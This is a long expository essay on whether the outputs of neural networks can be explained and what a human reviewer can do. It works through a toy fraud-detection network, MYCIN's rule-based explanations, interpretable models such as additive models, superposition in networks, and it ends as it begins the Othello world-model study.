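# Explaining neural network outputs, and whether a human in the loop can do it

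## The network, the reviewer and the argument

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many small weighted sums. Programmers choose how the sums connect, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights from examples. Neural networks recognise faces, read handwriting, score loan applications and, in the form of large language models, write text.

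Where a wrong output could do harm, organisations often require a person, called the human in the loop or reviewer, to approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect. Many reviewers must also answer to somebody else for the output. Jason Matheny, who later directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used to ask intelligence analysts whether they would use an AI model that forecast weapons tests and disease outbreaks. Scientific American reported that they would, provided they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense.

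Neural network outputs are hard to explain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses the word "opacity" for the difficulty of understanding why such systems decide as they do, and adds that sometimes nobody can. Some people make the stronger claim that a human reviewer cannot explain the network's output at all, and can only solve the case alone and present the solution as if it were the network's reason. The argument for that claim is a chain of steps, which are easier to judge using a real network as an example.

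### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A popular choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" only because their values are neither the network's inputs nor its outputs.

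Suppose a bank wants to catch payments with stolen cards, and has two facts about each payment. The first, x1, is 1 if the card is in use abroad and 0 if it is in use at home. The second, x2, is 1 if the customer's phone is abroad and 0 if the phone is at home. The bank's network has two hidden units and an output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

An output of 1 flags the payment and an output of 0 lets it through. The network consists of eight numbers: four input weights (all 1), two biases (0 and −1) and two output weights (1 and −2). Its two yes-or-no inputs have only four possible combinations.

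| Card (x1) | Phone (x2) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home (0) | home (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| home (0) | abroad (1) | 1 | 0 | 1, flag |
| abroad (1) | home (0) | 1 | 0 | 1, flag |
| abroad (1) | abroad (1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

So the network flags a payment exactly when the two signals disagree, which is a sensible policy. If the card is abroad and the phone is at home, a thief may have taken the card there. If the card is used at home while the phone is abroad, someone may be spending the owner's money while the owner travels. When both are abroad, the customer is probably on holiday.

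Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. The eight numbers come from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, though the bank example does not. The textbook includes XOR because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the simplest kind can compute it. Such a unit flags a payment when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. To let the home-home payment through, b must be zero or less. To flag the two mixed cases, w1 + b and w2 + b must both be above zero, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is above zero too. Since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b is at least as large as that sum, so the unit also flags the holidaymaker's payment. Getting all four cases right takes several units in combination.

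Nobody can point to the rule in the eight numbers. A reader can use the table to work out that h1 counts how many of the signals are abroad, that h2 is 1 only when both are, and that the output is h1 minus twice h2, but the reader has to supply that interpretation. None of the eight numbers means "disagree", and the −2 has no particular meaning by itself because its effect depends on the other seven. A programmer could have written the same check as one line, "flag if card and phone are in different places", and a rule-based program could then print that line as its reason.

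The behaviour does not pin down the numbers either. Here is a second network for the same job:

- g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- output = g1 + g2

This network also has eight numbers, including its two zero biases, and it gives the same answer in all four cases but computes it differently. The unit g1 is active only when the card is abroad without the phone, g2 is active only when the phone is abroad without the card, and no part of the network counts anything. We will call the original the counting network and this one the comparing network. A person who sees only payments and flags could not tell which one the bank runs, even after years of watching.

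Anyone can recover the rule of a network with two yes-or-no inputs by trying all four cases, but thirty such inputs give more than a billion cases, and a language model takes in whole documents. Jurafsky and Martin write of networks with millions of parameters (weights and biases), and the largest language models have hundreds of billions.

### What training does

Jurafsky and Martin picked the XOR weights by hand, but real networks get theirs from training. In its basic form, training needs many examples, each labelled with the correct output. The procedure runs an example through the network and measures the gap between the output and the label with a formula called the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a step called gradient descent. The procedure then repeats with the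 next examples. The calculation is harder for weights in early layers because the loss only appears at the very end, so an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network one layer at a time.

One weight of the fraud check is enough to show this. Suppose training has got seven of the numbers right, but the last output weight is −1 when it should be −2. Three of the four cases still come out correctly, because h2 is zero in them and the wrong weight has no effect. The holidaymaker's payment comes out as 2 − 1 = 1, but its label is 0. We can use the squared gap between output and label as the loss (classifiers more often use cross-entropy, but the arithmetic is messier). The loss is then 1, and its slope with respect to the wrong weight is 2 × gap × h2 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, and the output falls from 1 to 0.8. The next step takes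 the weight to −1.36. If the other seven numbers stay fixed, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the weight gradually approaches −2.

The procedure received only a label of 0 for the pair (1, 1). Labels of this kind don't include the reason for an answer, so the label left out the fact that the customer was on holiday. The procedure also had no way to represent that fact.

A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. Human text is full of reasons, so the training data at least includes them, but the loss measures only how much probability the model gave to the word that came next.

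Training also shapes what the hidden layers compute, which can be useful even if no person would have written it down. In the counting network, for example, "card abroad, phone at home" and "phone abroad, card at home" both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this merger lets the output unit solve the problem. It also means that, from the hidden layer onwards, the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of theft.

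### The human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than its use for chatbots and has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to three sources in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, it meant a person who must prevent unintended harm. In debates over autonomous weapons, it meant a person who must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, it meant someone whose labels and corrections are used for further training. A person who authorises a strike or blocks a bank card may well owe someone an explanation, unlike a person who labels pictures to improve a classifier. "Reviewer" here means the person who may owe that explanation.

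*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes in-the-loop review, where a person must approve each output, from on-the-loop monitoring, where a supervisor watches how the system behaves in aggregate. It also separates substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning, from ceremonial review, which amounts to a signature. An organisation chart would not show which of these two a reviewer does. The bank's reviewer who clicks "confirm" on the flagged Lisbon payment may have done either, depending on whether they had any grounds for confirming it.

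A person who asks "why did the network flag this?" wants grounds for the flag, but the question can mean at least three different things.

### Three questions in one "why"

For example, someone pays with a card in Lisbon while the cardholder's phone is at home in Leeds. The network outputs 1, and the card stops working.

*What process produced the output?* The hidden units took the values 1 and 0, and 1 − 2·0 = 1. This process explanation is true and complete. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) uses a refused loan to split this kind of question further. The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused, and also what would have had to be different to get it. The arithmetic answers both questions for the Lisbon payment, and shows that the output would drop to 0 if the phone were abroad.

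*What justifies it?* If a card is used in a different country from its owner's phone, somebody else may have the card, and a fraud investigator would accept that as a reason to stop the payment. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a definition that fits this example, in which a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how it was reached. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction, but for them a justification is meant to make a decision acceptable to the people who receive it. This is slightly different, since people sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones.

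*Is it right?* The bank rings the customer and asks.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Someone who had never heard of card theft could check every line of the arithmetic without learning why a bank would want to block this payment. The justification fits the counting network and the comparing network equally well, so it cannot describe what either of them did. It can also distinguish cases that a network processes identically. If the two signals are swapped, so that the phone is in Lisbon and the card is in Leeds, the investigator tells a different story, about a thief who stayed at home, but the counting network goes through the same hidden values as before.

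Neither answer settles whether the flag was right. The customer may have flown to Lisbon and left the phone at home, in which case the payment was genuine and the flag was a false alarm, even though the arithmetic was correct and the investigator's reason was reasonable. The network can also miss fraud, since it outputs 0 when a thief takes both the card and the phone abroad.

A correct output doesn't show that a network reached it for a good reason. Gilpin and colleagues describe an image classifier that identified cancerous scans very accurately because it had learned the resolution of the scanner camera, and high resolution went with cancer in that data. A doctor checking the outputs one at a time would have found most of them correct and could have given sound medical reasons for many. Those reasons would have had nothing to do with how the classifier worked, and it would have started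 making errors when a hospital changed its scanner.

The mix-up matters in practice because people who demand an "explanation" do not always say which sort they want. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper about credit scoring, cites European guidance under which an adequate account of an automated decision covers both how the system builds a person's profile and why the categories of data are relevant. Explaining how the profile is built means describing a process, but explaining why the data are relevant requires a justification, which no trace of the arithmetic could supply.

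### The argument, step by step

With those distinctions in place, the case against the reviewer goes like this:

1. The network holds no explicit knowledge model, meaning no store of separate statements or rules that a person could read and a program could cite.
2. The network keeps no record of reasoning.
3. The reviewer therefore sees only the input and the output.
4. So any reasons the reviewer gives for the output are the reviewer's own.
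5. So the reviewer must reason from scratch, solving the case as if the network had never run, and the resulting explanation is about the case and not about the network.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) contain parts of this chain, but no single author sets out all of it. It sounds convincing when applied to the Lisbon payment. The reviewer sees "card abroad, phone at home, flagged", supplies the idea of a thief, and writes "possible stolen card" in the box marked "reason". But the links of the chain are of different kinds, and different kinds of evidence could disprove them.

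The claim about explicit knowledge concerns what is inside networks, so the evidence for and against it comes from researchers who examine their internals. The mild version of the claim is that networks do not store what they learn as a list of sentences. The strong version appears in a commentary in Communications of the ACM, which calls deep networks "utterly unexplainable" and holds that they contain no concepts at all, only tiny features without meaning. Neither fraud network in the toy example contains a written rule, yet one unit of the comparing network responds exactly to the concept "card abroad without the phone". The example proves little about networks with billions of weights, but it does show that a network without readable rules can still contain a readable concept. Evidence that a network has no readable rules is therefore not yet evidence that nothing in it is readable.

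Whether a network keeps a record of its reasoning depends heavily on what "reasoning" means. The fraud check computes the intermediate values h1 and h2, and an engineer can save them for every payment. The same holds for a network of any size. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in a talk that neural networks run on ordinary computers, so a step-by-step account of every output must exist, but that no human would accept a list of billions or trillions of arithmetic operations as an explanation (Lee, in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*). Whether anyone can reduce such a list to something shorter that is still true remains an open question. The text that many language models write on the way to an answer is another candidate for a record. Experiments can test whether that text is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer.

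The third step describes an arrangement between a person and a system, which people can change. A reviewer who gets a bare flag sees only the input and output. Explainable AI methods can add a score for how much each input contributed. The reviewer of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, may see much more. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, tool choices, plans and exchanges with other components, all of it dense and arriving fast. The argument depends on whether this extra material gives true information about the process and whether a person can use it in the time available. Studies of explanation methods address the first question, and studies of reviewers address the second.

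Step 4 is an inference that depends on the claim that the reviewer sees nothing of the network's process. If that claim holds, the inference looks hard to avoid, because a person with no information about which of two networks is running cannot be reporting on the one that is. If some faithful information reaches the reviewer, the reviewer's reasons could partly be the network's. People also explain their colleagues' decisions, and their own, without looking inside anybody's head. We can tell from psychological research on the accuracy of those explanations whether humans meet the standard that the argument sets for machines.

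The last step draws two conclusions, and one can be true when the other is false. The first, that checking an output takes as much effort as producing it, is sometimes plainly false. The bank's reviewer can settle the Lisbon payment with a phone call, and a person can check a filled-in sudoku far faster than they could solve it. Computer scientists call something a certificate when it comes with an answer and makes that answer much easier to check than to find. The evidence on effort therefore comes from tasks with and without certificates, and from experiments that count how often reviewers catch a model's mistakes.

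The other conclusion is that the reviewer ends up explaining the payment and not the network. Easy checking doesn't refute this, because a phone call to the customer shows whether the flag was right but doesn't make the eight numbers any easier to understand. How much that matters depends on who is asking, and the evidence on this comes partly from law, which sometimes specifies what a person affected by a decision may demand. A customer stranded in Lisbon without a working card mostly wants a sensible reason and the card restored, whereas an auditor who suspects that the system penalises people who travel without a phone needs to know what the network does with x2.

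## How programs with readable rules explain themselves

The first two steps of the argument concern two things that networks lack, a store of readable rules and a record of reasoning. Some older programs have both. The best documented is MYCIN, a medical adviser that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s. A doctor typed in facts about a patient with a serious infection, and MYCIN printed the likely bacteria and recommended an antibiotic and dose. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* quotes a grant application from as early as 1973, in which the researchers proposed a program that could explain its knowledge and justify its recommendations, though MYCIN turned out to be much better at explaining than at justifying.

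### Rules that a computer runs and a doctor reads

MYCIN's designers kept the medical knowledge separate from the code that applied it. The knowledge consisted of about 500 if-then rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. For example, if an organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), Rule 36 concludes with a strength of 0.6 that it is a Bacteroides.

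Each rule was code that the computer executed. The programmers built the rules from 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN could also turn any rule into a sentence. Programmers can instead write explanations by hand and store them next to the code, but Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that these explanations can become false when someone changes the code without changing the text. MYCIN avoided this problem because it generated each sentence from the rule it had just run.

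*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session that shows how MYCIN's rules worked together. MYCIN's goal is to identify a bacterium grown from a patient's blood, so it looks up the rules for determining a bacterium's identity. One of them, rule 3, requires the bacterium's category, which nobody has entered. Finding the category therefore becomes a new goal, and MYCIN looks up the rules for determining it. Working from a goal back to the facts it depends on is called backward chaining.

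Rule 37, one of the rules about categories, applies if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. It concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. MYCIN already has the stain, shape and oxygen results. It has no rule for working out where the patient caught the infection, so it prompts the doctor for this in question 15 of the consultation.

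Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then prints that the answer will help determine the category, lists the conditions of rule 37 it has already established, and shows the one missing. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and prints that it needs the category for rule 3, in order to identify the organism.

The HOW command goes in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program cites rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the question's number.

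These strengths are called certainty factors, and they run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the doctor answers that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN gives a set of conditions the certainty of its least certain member. If we take the doctor's own entries as certain, that is the oxygen result, at 0.8. MYCIN multiplies this by the rule's strength and gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the enterobacteriaceae.

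If a second rule supported the same family with 0.5, MYCIN would combine the two using a formula that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives for positive factors, X + Y(1 − X). Each new piece of supporting evidence adds a fraction Y of the gap between X and 1, where 1 is certainty. The result here is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

MYCIN could answer such questions because it kept a record of every consultation, organised as a tree of goals. The record showed which rules it had tried for each goal, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. In one example from Scott and colleagues, a doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that an organism is E. coli. The reply lists the doctor's own earlier guess, with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules that raised the certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. Another doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The answer is that the only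 relevant rule requires a round organism, and this one is a rod.

A doctor who reviews MYCIN's advice is in a much better position than the bank's reviewer, who sees only a flag. The doctor can find the weakest step in the reasoning, which in our consultation is the oxygen result, and ask the laboratory to repeat the test. That takes some medical knowledge, but the doctor doesn't have to diagnose the patient from scratch.

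MYCIN could read its own rules, but it could not read the code that controlled which rules it tried and when. Scott and colleagues wrote separate routines with knowledge of how that code worked built in, so those parts of an explanation were only as accurate as the programmers had made them.

### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled knowing what all the words meant but not understanding why the rule was correct.

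The reason is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule includes none of this. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981; journal version 1983) argues that such omissions were typical. MYCIN could print the rule it had used, but not the reasons for believing it.

The gap became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. GUIDON could not explain why the rules were true, and some of the reasoning was hidden in the order of their conditions. For example, one rule checks that a patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics but never stated it. The order of the rules themselves had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them by number, so there was no strategy that could explain to a student why it considered one disease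 before another.

The certainty factors also hid reasons. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most of them mixed probability with harms and benefits. A rule about burned patients gives extra weight to the bacterium Pseudomonas, partly because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw the number could not tell how much of it reflected the likelihood of Pseudomonas and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

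Not knowing the reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. Clancey observes that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they can think about why it exists. A doctor who knows that a rule against giving children a drug exists to prevent stained teeth might break it to save a child's life if no other drug would work, but someone who knows only the rule can't make that judgement.

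Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above the useful one. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who doesn't know what the baking powder is for, because the recipe works without giving the reason. When a doctor asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it replied, accurately but almost uselessly, that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Its other explanations also included bookkeeping that only the computer needed, such as adding an item to a list of reasons.

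With XPLAIN, Swartout tried to record the missing reasons. It used an automatic programmer, a program that writes other programs, to produce the digitalis adviser from two sources. The first was a set of medical facts, for example that low potassium and high calcium both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, as digitalis does. The second was a set of general principles about treatment. One was that the program should check for any finding that makes a drug's harmful effect worse, and reduce the dose if it is present.

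The automatic programmer matched that principle against the facts, found potassium and calcium, and wrote a check for each. It also saved the match. When a doctor asked why the adviser checked the potassium level, XPLAIN could use the match to print the reason: low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, so the adviser lowers the dose when potassium is low.

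This is a real justification, and it is faithful because the program contains the potassium check for that reason. XPLAIN still depended on what people had entered. Its medical model had no numerical weights, and XPLAIN prompted the developer for any number the program needed. In the old adviser, high calcium multiplied the dose by 0.75. XPLAIN could explain why high calcium should lower the dose, but it could not have justified a figure like 0.75.

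No program could include every reason. Clancey notes that explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding, and that where to stop depends on who is asking and what they already know. The 1993 notes go further, treating justifications as records of why people designed a model as they did, which others can dispute, rather than as objective proof that a rule is correct.

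A program with readable rules can justify its conclusions only if someone has also put in the reasons. MYCIN had readable rules and an excellent record, but it still gave only process explanations for much of what doctors might ask. The argument against the reviewer, however, depends on the idea that readable rules would make explanation possible.

### Models that learn but stay readable

MYCIN's rules came from interviews with doctors, which is slow work. Interpretable models learn from examples, as networks do, but in a form simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. An important family is the additive model, which computes a score as a sum of separate terms:

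score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f12(x1, x2) + …

Here b is a starting value and each f is a curve or small table fitted during training. One term might give the contribution of age and another that of blood pressure. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as f12. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a popular version from Microsoft Research, the explainable boosting machine. A person can plot every term and see exactly how much each one added to a particular prediction.

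In the bank's fraud check, an additive model without pair terms fails for the same reason as a single unit. Adding one pair term solves the problem with a table of four numbers, which are 0 when the card and phone are in the same place and 1 when they are not. That table is easy to read, but a table for a pattern that depended on many inputs at once would be far too large to read.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example of why readable rules are useful. In the 1990s, several teams trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another team used a method that learned readable rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

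Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned this pattern. They could not see what else it might have learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

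Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to pneumonia data, and it learned the same false lesson. This time the lesson appeared as a visible term that an expert could delete or redraw.

The asthma term is a perfectly faithful process explanation, since having asthma did lower the score, but it is a terrible reason for sending someone home. The doctors needed knowledge from outside the model to see the problem. Because the term was readable, they knew where to look, and checking it once was enough to settle the matter for every future patient with asthma. A reviewer who checked the network's outputs case by case might have needed a long time to spot the pattern.

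Cynthia Rudin built a general argument on cases like this one in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin criticizes post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. If such an explanation matched the model's behaviour in every case, people could use it instead of the model. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which. Rudin concludes that decisions about health or liberty should use a model that needs no separate explanation, if one performs as well.

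Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its workings are secret, and it can use more than a hundred pieces of information. A three-line rule list that uses only age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

The logical part of the argument doesn't quite follow, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. A doctor, for example, can truthfully give the main reason for a diagnosis and omit the rest. The practical part is harder to answer, because if a readable model performs equally well, it's difficult to see what a court gains from an unreadable one.

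### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's case depends heavily on that condition. Her claim is about data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure, and recent tests on such data mostly support it.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested how well ten models could identify people who had already had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. A model's score was the chance that it ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the main set of questions, the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.8430. The best model, a large pretrained network, scored 0.8440 but took about 19 minutes to process a batch of people that the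 explainable boosting machine processed in a tenth of a second. Plain logistic regression, a much older method, scored 0.8405.

Ten very different models scored within half a point of each other, so the survey answers probably contain little more that a model could use. The choice of questions mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had included questions about whether the person had ever had a chest scan or a diagnosis of heart disease, both of which often come after a heart attack. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed those two questions, every model lost about five points.

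The same study also tested whether readability helps people repair a model. At a single cut-off, the readable model detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men and 75.4% in women. Deleting every term that mentioned sex left a gap of about four percentage points, because other answers partly indicated sex. Editing the terms and then adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women did equally well, and this method also worked on an unreadable model. The repair therefore didn't require a readable model, although with a readable model people could see exactly what they had changed.

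*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found a similar result in a wider comparison of six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average score, 0.9188, just ahead of two standard black-box methods at 0.9174 and 0.9168. The paper's own, more compact models trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so compactness lowered the score even though readability in principle did not. Compactness matters to a reviewer because a sum of dozens of curves and pair tables, though open to inspection, is far too much to take in during a busy shift.

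Choosing a standard interpretable model can reduce accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all of the paper's datasets and tied with logistic regression on one. It still performed slightly worse than a strong black-box method on some datasets.

Choosing the right interpretable method is not easy either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas did best, fairly predictably. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and the measured properties of a dataset did not reliably show which one to choose. The study included no black-box models, so it can't settle the dispute over whether interpretable methods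 are less accurate.

An organisation that insists on a black box for tables of meaningful facts should therefore have to show what it gains. These results do not carry over to photographs or free text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a sum with one curve per pixel would be readable only in a technical sense, and no existing additive model can write a letter.

### Putting rules and networks together

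Some researchers think AI needs explicit knowledge for language and general reasoning too. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus list sixteen abilities a trustworthy system should have, beginning with explanation. A person should be able to keep asking "why?" and get a more basic reason each time, until the system reaches statements it takes as given.

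This is a much more ambitious version of MYCIN's WHY command. Lenat had led the Cyc project since 1984, and its staff had written tens of millions of statements of everyday knowledge in a formal language. Lenat and Marcus propose combining such a system with language models and using its explicit knowledge to check what the models write. Cyc would still face Clancey's problem, because its reasons go only as deep as the statements people have entered.

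Walid Saba makes a more sweeping argument in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines two robots that must work out 3 × (5 + 2). One applies definitions of addition and multiplication and can show each step. The other has learned from examples and produces 21 by finding something similar in its training. Saba concludes that only the first robot can explain its answer or handle sums unlike any it has met. The complaint that networks lack structured symbols goes back at least to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988. Saba also predicts that networks will never reason well, which looks wrong now that they produce mathematical proofs that computers can check.

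Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case for explicit rules. The first robot uses the definition of multiplication, which is also what makes 21 correct, so one trace both explains how the robot got its answer and justifies that answer. The tetracycline rule is good because of a fact about teeth that the program never used, so a trace of that program explains its output without justifying it.

Many current systems combine Saba's two robots. A language model can turn a question into a line of code and pass it to an ordinary program, which calculates the result. A person can inspect every step of that calculation. But if the question was in words, the calculation doesn't show why the network translated it as 3 × (5 + 2) and not 3 × 5 + 2.

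Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) divides the work in a similar way. A rule-based engine derives facts about a geometry problem, and when it can't complete the proof, a language model suggests drawing an extra point or line. A person can follow each deduction in the finished proof but can't see why the model suggested a particular point or line.

*Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) proposes a way to explain the network part as well, mainly for medical images. The method would extract rules and concepts from a trained network, check them against medical knowledge, use them to explain outputs to doctors, and use the doctors' corrections to train a new network. Mileo presents this as a research direction, not a finished system. The difficult part is the extraction. Mileo expects the extracted description to reproduce some of the network's behaviour,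 and where the two differ, a trace through the rules would not describe what the network did.

If a modern MYCIN used an image network to read the microscope slide and the old rules for everything else, the doctor could still type WHY to follow the goals upwards, or HOW to follow the evidence down through rules 3, 37 and 27. But the explanation would stop at the Gram stain. Where MYCIN once printed "You said so", the record would show only that the network had classified the slide as Gram-negative.

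## Where a network keeps what it knows, and how far it can be read

The image network in that modern MYCIN must contain something that separates Gram-negative slides from the rest, or it could not classify them. The argument against the reviewer begins with the claims that this knowledge has no readable form and that the network keeps no record of using it. Researchers with a copy of a network can test both claims, because they can save every number it computes, change some of them and run it again.

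### Six concepts in four neurons

A single hidden unit, or neuron, sometimes represents one concept. In the bank's fraud check, for example, one unit in the comparing network is active only when the card is abroad without the phone. This is rare in large networks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons in language models typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions. A concept in such a network corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns, an arrangement called a distributed representation.

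Part of the reason is probably superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts (researchers call them features) than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that very small networks learn to do this when the features rarely occur together. As an illustration, suppose a larger bank network has to recognise six kinds of payment with only four neurons, n1 to n4. It can give each kind its own pair:

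| Kind of payment | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| gambling | n1, n2 |
| hospital bill | n1, n3 |
| air ticket | n1, n4 |
| charity | n2, n3 |
| school fees | n2, n4 |
| groceries | n3, n4 |

The neuron n1 is active for gambling, hospital bills and air tickets, so a person who studied n1 alone would be confused. A later unit can still identify gambling exactly by computing max(0, n1 + n2 − 1). The result is 1 for a gambling payment (1 + 1 − 1), 0 for a hospital bill (1 + 0 − 1), and also 0 for groceries.

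This encoding fails when concepts occur together. If a customer buys groceries and a lottery ticket in one payment, all four neurons are active and the same formula gives 1 for every pair, so the network also wrongly detects a hospital bill, an air ticket, a charity and school fees. Superposition is useful only because most concepts are absent most of the time.

### Whether patterns can have parts

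Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that networks of this kind cannot explain thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". That is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can swap places. But a network that represents a sentence by activating units for John, loving and Mary activates the same three units for both sentences. Giving each sentence its own unit would distinguish them, but then a network could represent one without being able to represent the other. A network could also imitate a symbol system, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the symbols would then explain its behaviour and the network would only be the hardware.

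Connectionists, the researchers who modelled the mind with networks, replied that a pattern can have parts without a separate unit for each part. Paul Smolensky published a general method in 1990. Here is a simplified version. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 2) and Mary the pair (3, 1), and store each sentence as two pairs, lover plus loved and lover minus loved:

- John loves Mary: (4, 3) and (−2, 1)
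- Mary loves John: (4, 3) and (2, −1)

Every number now mixes both people, so none of them stands for John. But adding the two pairs and halving the sum always recovers the lover. For "John loves Mary" the sum is (2, 4), and half is (1, 2), which is John. This method works for any two people, so a network that can store one sentence can store the other.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that parts which appear only after a calculation cannot cause anything. Researchers can test this in a trained network by altering the supposed part and seeing whether the output changes.

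In Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba presents an old objection as a proof that nobody can ever explain a neural network. He takes explaining to mean running an inference backwards, and points out that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could give a neuron an output of 0.87. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell which combination produced it. An engineer who has the weights and saves the inputs does not need to run anything backwards, but still has to find out what the numbers mean.

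The bank's reviewer, however, is in the position Saba describes. The counting network and the comparing network give the same answers in all four ordinary cases. Suppose the bank's location data gets worse, and the bank starts entering 0.5 when it can't tell whether a card or phone is abroad. If both locations are uncertain, the counting network computes h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and flags the payment with an output of 1. The comparing network computes max(0, 0) twice and outputs 0. (If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that the card and phone are in different places is one half, so neither network is right.) A reviewer who knew only the four ordinary cases could not have predicted whether the payment would be flagged. An engineer could find out in a second by running the network with both inputs set to 0.5.

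### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence that networks can hold structured knowledge comes from the board game Othello. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without ever giving it a board or the rules.

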